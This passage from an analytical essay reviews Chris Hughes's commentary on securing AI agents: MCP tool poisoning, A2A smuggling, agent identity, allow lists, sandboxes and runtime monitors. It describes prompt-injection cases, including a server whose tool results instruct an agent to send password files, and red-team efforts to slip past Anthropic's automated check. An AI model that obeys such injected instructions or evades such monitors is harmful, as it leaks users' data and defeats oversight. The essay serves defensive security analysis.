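Unit 42 calls this a new attack vector, and Hughes repeats the phrase without comment. The attack exploits the same weakness as tool poisoning, but A2A also lets the attacker converse with the assistant. A malicious agent can start with harmless questions and adapt each message to the assistant's replies, which a tool description can't do.

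### Hughes's view of identity in 2026

Hughes (2026) put "the Identity Perimeter Fallacy" in the headline of issue #82 in January. The phrase challenges the security slogan that identity is the new perimeter, and the argument came from an article he recommended. According to the article, agents need broad permissions to be useful, but nobody can fully predict what they will do with them. A system can determine whether an action is authorized, but it is harder to determine whether the action is appropriate. The article also held that giving agents permissions only when they need them fails for the same reason.

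By March Hughes was more hopeful. Issue #89 of Resilient Cyber (2026) covered Posta's working demonstration of AAuth, a proposed protocol for agents. The demonstration dealt with tying an agent to the permissions someone has delegated to it and keeping a record as the agent moves between services. Hughes wrote that practical designs were "finally catching up" with the theory, but he warned that large gaps remained between MCP's specification and its deployment.

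In April, issue #94 relayed research from Material Security, whose product Hughes had recently used as the example in an article on workspace security. Material argued that OAuth was designed for people, and that MCP makes matters worse by relying on dynamic registration, which lets any unknown program register itself as a client. Companies then struggle to monitor these clients or revoke their tokens. Hughes concluded that the Vercel breach "proved the point".

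The incident supports only part of the argument. In his account, an employee gave a product too much access and a thief used the token; anonymous registration played no role. The criticism of MCP was also partly out of date, since the November 2025 version already let clients identify themselves by a web address. Dynamic registration also had a purpose. Varda notes that OAuth assumed developers would register their program with each service in advance, which they cannot do when an agent connects to servers they didn't anticipate.

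Hughes made his fullest statement a week later, in *Identity Is the Agentic AI Problem*. He introduced it in issue #95 of Resilient Cyber as an article on why identity, "not model security", is the foundational unsolved problem for agents. Its central idea comes from Karl McGuinness, a former chief product architect at Okta, who says that agents need grants of authority, which would state what an agent may do now for a particular task, more than passports, which establish who the agent is.

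The same issue relays Khaled Zaky's argument that delegation is harder than authentication. The employee authorizes the assistant, the assistant delegates to the travel agency's agent, and that agent may delegate again to a booking agent. OAuth handles the first step well but gives no clear record of what authority passed down the chain. If the booking agent misuses the employee's data, it is unclear whether the employee or one of the agents in between is responsible.

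One possible answer is what McGuinness calls a mission, an approved description of the task that accompanies the agent's requests. If the assistant's mission is to book a train, a request for the supplier's emails falls outside it. A system that could recognize this would stop the smuggling attack described above. But McGuinness doubts whether the current version of AAuth is strong enough to contain an agent, rather than just record which mission its actions belonged to.

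The industry also has not agreed on a standard. Hughes counts three major approaches, from AAuth, Google and Microsoft, and warns that fragmentation could set the industry back years. The name AAuth refers to two different things, which Hughes does not point out. His article uses it for an OAuth extension by Jonathan Rosenberg and Patrick White, while issue #95 uses it for a separate protocol by Dick Hardt, an author of OAuth 2.0.

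Hughes also has not settled what temporary permissions can achieve. In January he recommended an article that said they fail for agents. In the spring he praised the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), an industry group, for making them a core principle. Then his Resilient Cyber podcast episode with McGuinness, *Identity as Infrastructure in the Agentic Era*, presented the argument that no improvement in credentials, scopes or temporary access closes the gap. These positions are compatible if temporary permissions limit how much an agent can do wrong but don't make it choose correctly, though Hughes does not say this explicitly.

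### Why companies still need identity controls

Okta, which sells identity products, goes furthest and overstates the case by arguing that every agent security problem is really one of identity and authorization. The malicious Postmark server had permission to send email because it needed that permission to work, and the agency's agent in the smuggling example uses its real identity.

The more modest case is convincing. CoSAI's *After RSAC 2026 the MCP Security Question Everyone Kept Asking* describes a flaw at the software company Asana in May 2025 that exposed data between customers and affected up to 1,000 organizations. It attributes the flaw to a failure to apply access controls that security teams have understood for decades, and recommends exchanging tokens at every boundary between systems. The data could leak without anyone deceiving a model, so a better model would not have prevented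 it.

Hughes argues that monitoring, policy enforcement and incident response all depend on knowing which agent acted, who authorized it and what it was allowed to do. In practice he is right, because a company that finds a misbehaving agent cannot cut off its access without knowing which credentials it holds, and if ten agents share one key, revoking the key stops all ten. Permissions also limit what a deceived agent can give away. The office can't stop the travel agency's agent from asking for the supplier's emails, but if the assistant's token for booking trips covers only the calendar, the email server will refuse the search.

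## Hughes's recommendations and how far they go

Most of the specific controls Hughes recommends for MCP come from other people. In issue #43 of Resilient Cyber (April 2025), he passed on three rules from Rosenzweig at Block. A company should install only well-maintained servers from trusted sources, use signatures or integrity checks to confirm that it is running the expected code, and keep an allow list so that employees can use only servers someone has reviewed. Rosenzweig also wanted a person to approve risky actions, such as changes to production systems. Hughes took the problem of "shadow MCP", servers that employees run without the security team's knowledge, from Caleb Sima.

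In May 2025 Hughes recommended MAESTRO, a method for working out what could go wrong in an agent system. That November, in issue #72 of Resilient Cyber, he recommended OWASP's *A Practical Guide for Securely Using Third-Party MCP Servers* (2025), which advises using scanners, sandboxes and a trusted registry. In two articles from early 2026 that are much more his own, *Securing AI Where It Acts* and *The Agentic AI Governance Blind Spot*, he argues that companies must watch and control agents while they work.

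| Control | What it does | What it stops | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trusted publisher | Limits whose code the company runs | Impostor packages | Honest bugs; a publisher who turns hostile |
| Signing | Shows who published the code and that nobody altered it since | Tampered copies | Harmful code signed by its own author |
| Allow list | Blocks servers nobody has approved | Shadow servers, where the company can enforce the list | Later changes, unless the list fixes the version |
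| Scanner | Searches code and tool descriptions for warning signs | Known, visible kinds of poisoning | Harmful text that arrives later, in a tool's results |
| Sandbox | Limits the files and networks a server can reach | Theft of files and passwords from the user's machine | Misuse of access the server needs for its job |
| Human approval | Lets a person refuse an action | Harm the person can see and recognizes | Hidden details; approval out of habit |
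| Runtime checks | Record or block actions as they happen | Actions that break a rule or look unusual | Harm that looks like ordinary work |

### Checking a server before it runs

The malicious Postmark server shows why an allow list needs to fix the version of each package. A company that had approved the package by name would have received the harmful sixteenth version automatically, and a signature would not have helped, because the author published that version himself. Errico, Ngiam and Sojan (2025), in *Securing the Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, recommend a private registry that keeps each server at the version the company reviewed and repeats the whole review before any update. Docker does part of this for local servers in its registry by tying each one to a specific revision of its code. Requiring a review before every update also delays security fixes.

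A company can't control which version of a program runs on someone else's computer. It can record a remote server's tool descriptions and block the server if they change, but harmful instructions may also arrive in a tool's results. To demonstrate this, Errico and colleagues built a remote server with two tools, one for looking up documentation and one for sending feedback. When an agent sent feedback, the server returned a thank-you message claiming that company policy required more information, including the full contents of files that usually hold passwords. A scanner that read only the tool descriptions would have found nothing wrong.

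The term "trusted registry" can also be misleading. According to Errico and colleagues, the official MCP registry requires publishers to prove that they control a GitHub project or web domain, but it does not require a code review or malware scan. A registry can make approved servers easy to find, but someone still has to approve them.

Sandboxing is the most useful addition in the OWASP guide, because it limits damage from code that a reviewer misjudged. It would have contained the second server Koi found, which gave its author control of the user's machine. The Postmark case is harder because the harmful line added a hidden recipient to each email, so the copies probably left through Postmark's own service, which the server had to reach to work. Limits on outbound network destinations therefore probably would not have prevented that theft, although SC Media's *MCP servers emerge as new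 supply chain risk as real attacks accelerate*, produced in partnership with OWASP, suggests they could have. To catch the copies, a company would have had to compare the recipients the assistant requested with those the service received.

### MAESTRO

Threat modeling means asking in advance what a system does, what can go wrong and what to do about it. Huang (2025) introduced MAESTRO, a version for AI agents, in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*. In Resilient Cyber's *Orchestrating Agentic AI Securely*, Hughes relays Huang's argument that older methods do not address systems that make their own decisions, learn from data an attacker may have poisoned, and interact with other agents through protocols such as MCP and A2A.

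MAESTRO divides an agent system into seven layers: the model, its data, the agent's software framework, the infrastructure, monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider market of agents and tools. A team lists the threats to each layer in turn. For the currency converter, the team would ask how the client handles a changed tool description at the framework layer, and whether anyone would notice email going to a stranger at the monitoring layer.

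These are good questions, but someone still has to build controls to block the threats they identify. Hughes doesn't claim otherwise. He calls MAESTRO "a great mental model" and concedes that people can debate whether the field needs another framework. He is not a neutral judge, since Huang is his friend and co-author. He also doesn't compare what teams find with and without MAESTRO. In *Taking Maestro in Stride*, the security firm Bishop Fox expects teams to use MAESTRO together with STRIDE, a method Microsoft developed in the 1990s.

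### Can people supervise every action?

In issue #86 of Resilient Cyber (2026), Hughes reported that experienced users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, run it in auto-approve mode "over 40% of the time", for up to 45 minutes. He said this should alarm security people and that users were moving toward less oversight.

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports the share of sessions, not of time, in which users let the agent act without individual approvals. The share is about 20% for users with fewer than 50 sessions and exceeds 40% by 750 sessions. All these users had signed up after 19 September 2025, so the most experienced were very heavy users.

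The 45-minute figure is a separate statistic that covers all interactive use of Claude Code, including sessions in which people approved each action. Only about one turn in a thousand lasted that long, and the median turn took 45 seconds. Hughes mentions the 99.9th percentile, but he then asks readers to imagine agents "running autonomously for 45 minutes at a time", which makes a rare case sound typical.

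He also leaves out that new users interrupted the agent in 5% of turns and experienced users in about 9%, which complicates his conclusion. Anthropic interprets this as a shift in how people supervise, from approving each step to stepping in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, though an interruption can come too late, and a user may interrupt only because the agent is slow. Hughes's description fits the data on approvals, but the study does not show that oversight as a whole declined.

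Later evidence supports his distrust of approvals better than the figures he used. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. The company also hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them what it was measuring. Partway through, each tester saw a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% refused, and the refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

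The testers were not working on their own projects, so they may have been less careful than usual, but the drop within a session suggests that frequent prompts wear people down. People take larger decisions more seriously. Claude Code users, for example, reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval. A company should therefore ask for approval only when the stakes are high, and show the employee exactly what will happen. Hughes recommends something similar in *Securing AI Where It Acts*, which reserves human approval for high-impact actions.

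### Hughes's case for runtime monitoring

In his article for Zenity, Hughes argues that security risk arises when an agent acts, not when a model generates text. An agent chooses its actions as it goes, carries information from one system to another and may finish before anyone looks. A review before deployment cannot cover every sequence of actions, so the company needs to see what the agent is doing, and why, while it works. In *The Agentic AI Governance Blind Spot*, which he republished in Resilient Cyber, he adds that a person may catch a model's mistake before it causes harm, but human review can't keep up with agents working at machine speed.

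Zenity, his employer, sells this kind of monitoring and first published both articles. The argument is sound within its limits, but it covers both recording the assistant's actions and blocking them. A record helps an investigator after an email has gone to the wrong person. To prevent that, the company needs a check that runs before the assistant sends the email and can block it.

The best figures on blocking come from Anthropic, which, like Zenity, has products to sell. In the study with paid testers, Anthropic's automated check blocked 89% of the dangerous commands. Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, then attacked the check with synthetic cases designed to get past it. After Anthropic improved the check, it missed 7% of these cases, down from 12%. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

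Another of Anthropic's results reveals little about how well its automated check works. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, made 720 prompt injection attempts against each of three Claude models with the check on, and none succeeded. But without the check, only 0.09% of attempts succeeded on average against Anthropic's latest models, so the check had almost nothing to stop. All these tests also involved a coding agent, so they provide little evidence of how well a monitor would judge office email.

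The monitoring products themselves also call for caution. Errico and colleagues, who work at companies with products in or near this market, support automatic checks but note that logs may not reveal an attack that resembles normal use. An attacker may also tamper with the logs. The US National Security Agency is more guarded about proxies, programs that sit between agents and MCP servers and inspect the messages that pass between them. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, published in May 2026, describes proxies as limited and still maturing, and advises particular care with sensitive data. Someone could also use a proxy that inspects every message to read them all.

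Hughes also described a different approach in issue #43, a Google DeepMind design that turns the user's request into a short program and checks what data goes into and out of each step. Such a system enforces rules about where data may go, so it does not have to recognize an attack. Hughes noted that its designers do not claim to have solved prompt injection.

### Do the main AI frameworks ignore agents?

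In *The Agentic AI Governance Blind Spot*, Hughes writes that three texts dominate discussion of AI governance: the AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency; the EU AI Act; and ISO 42001, an international standard for managing AI in organizations. He says none of them contains the word "agent" or "agentic", and calls this "a structural failure".

A rule can apply to AI agents without using the word "agent." The EU AI Act and NIST's framework both define AI systems as operating with varying levels of autonomy and influencing real or virtual environments, and an assistant that sends email fits that description. In his article for Zenity, Hughes himself says that NIST's framework and related guidance emphasize autonomy and real-world impact.

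His practical complaint is stronger, because Errico and colleagues also found that NIST's framework does not specifically address agents that choose their tools as they work, and that ISO 42001 has no specific controls for authenticating agents or monitoring their tool calls. A security team that followed either one could still not know which MCP servers its staff use. But Errico and colleagues also match their proposed MCP controls to parts of both frameworks, so a company can fit agents into them without waiting for new ones.

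Official work on agents has also moved quickly since. Hughes noted that NIST had asked for public input on agent security in January 2026, and in February he covered a NIST concept paper on agent identity and authorization. Australia's national cyber security center published *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* in the spring, and the NSA refers readers to it in its paper on MCP. The Center for Internet Security, the nonprofit behind a widely used set of security controls, issued the *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Agents Companion Guide* (2026) and the *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Companion Guide* (2026) on 20 April. These publications don't change the wording of the three texts, but they give companies plenty of other advice on agents.

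### What the NSA, CIS and Errico and colleagues add

All three sets of advice include the basic controls that Hughes passed on: vetted servers, some form of signing or verification, limited permissions and monitoring. This agreement is weaker confirmation than it might seem, because the NSA cites Invariant Labs, Narajala and Omar Santos, whose work Hughes also relied on or recommended, and the Center for Internet Security (CIS) wrote its guides with two security vendors, Astrix and Cequence.

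The newer documents are more useful where they are more specific. In its summary of the MCP guide, the Center for Internet Security (CIS) insists that a model's request never authorizes an action. The server or a gateway in front of it has to decide whether to allow the action, using rules the model cannot change. CIS also wants companies to record each server's capabilities and refuse new ones by default. Otherwise, if an update adds a "delete" tool to a server, every connected agent may be able to use it.

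Errico and colleagues suggest giving agents narrower tools. For example, a company could replace a tool that runs any database query with one that returns the revenue for a given month, so a deceived agent would have much less to misuse. They add that GitHub's official server offers more than 90 tools, including some that delete files, and that most applications make it hard to switch off the unwanted ones.

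The NSA advises companies to treat every tool's output as untrusted, even when the tool has passed a review. It also recommends keeping an inventory of servers and scanning the network for unapproved ones, which is a practical response to Sima's warning about shadow servers. But a network scan can miss a server that a developer's own application starts through STDIO, because the two exchange messages inside the developer's machine and need not open a network connection. Many developers run servers locally, so the company also has to check their laptops.

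The documents differ on what to log. CIS says to log identifiers and leave out sensitive content. The NSA wants the exact values in every tool call, and Errico and colleagues want the original request and the full response too, with personal data and passwords removed. A fuller log would be far more useful to an investigator, but also to a thief who obtained it.

They also differ on where servers should run. The NSA prefers local servers for private data, while Errico and colleagues would move servers off employees' machines and onto infrastructure the IT department manages. A server in the company's own data center satisfies both. An unrecorded server on a laptop keeps the data local, but the company can't supervise that server.

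### The controls in the office example

Suppose the office's IT department adopts all of this. It approves the email server and the converter, pins the converter to one version, and records its tool description. When the developer later adds the sentences about forwarding email, the client detects the change and blocks the tool until someone reviews it. If the sentences were there from the start, the department's protection depends on the first reviewer noticing them.

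The sandbox lets the converter contact only its source of exchange rates. This protects the employee's files from the converter's code, but the poisoned description still reaches the model because the client has to read it. The email server is the next barrier. It refuses recipients outside the existing thread, though it could instead show the employee the complete address and ask for approval. Such prompts would be rare enough for people to read. A runtime check could also detect that the employee asked for a reply to the supplier but the assistant addressed it to someone else.

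If the instructions come from the supplier's own email, only the recipient rule, the prompt and the runtime check remain. The converter could cause a wrong price just by returning a false rate, and all three could miss it. The company can address that risk more easily by replacing the stranger's converter with its own than by using any control in the table, because currency conversion takes only a few lines of code.
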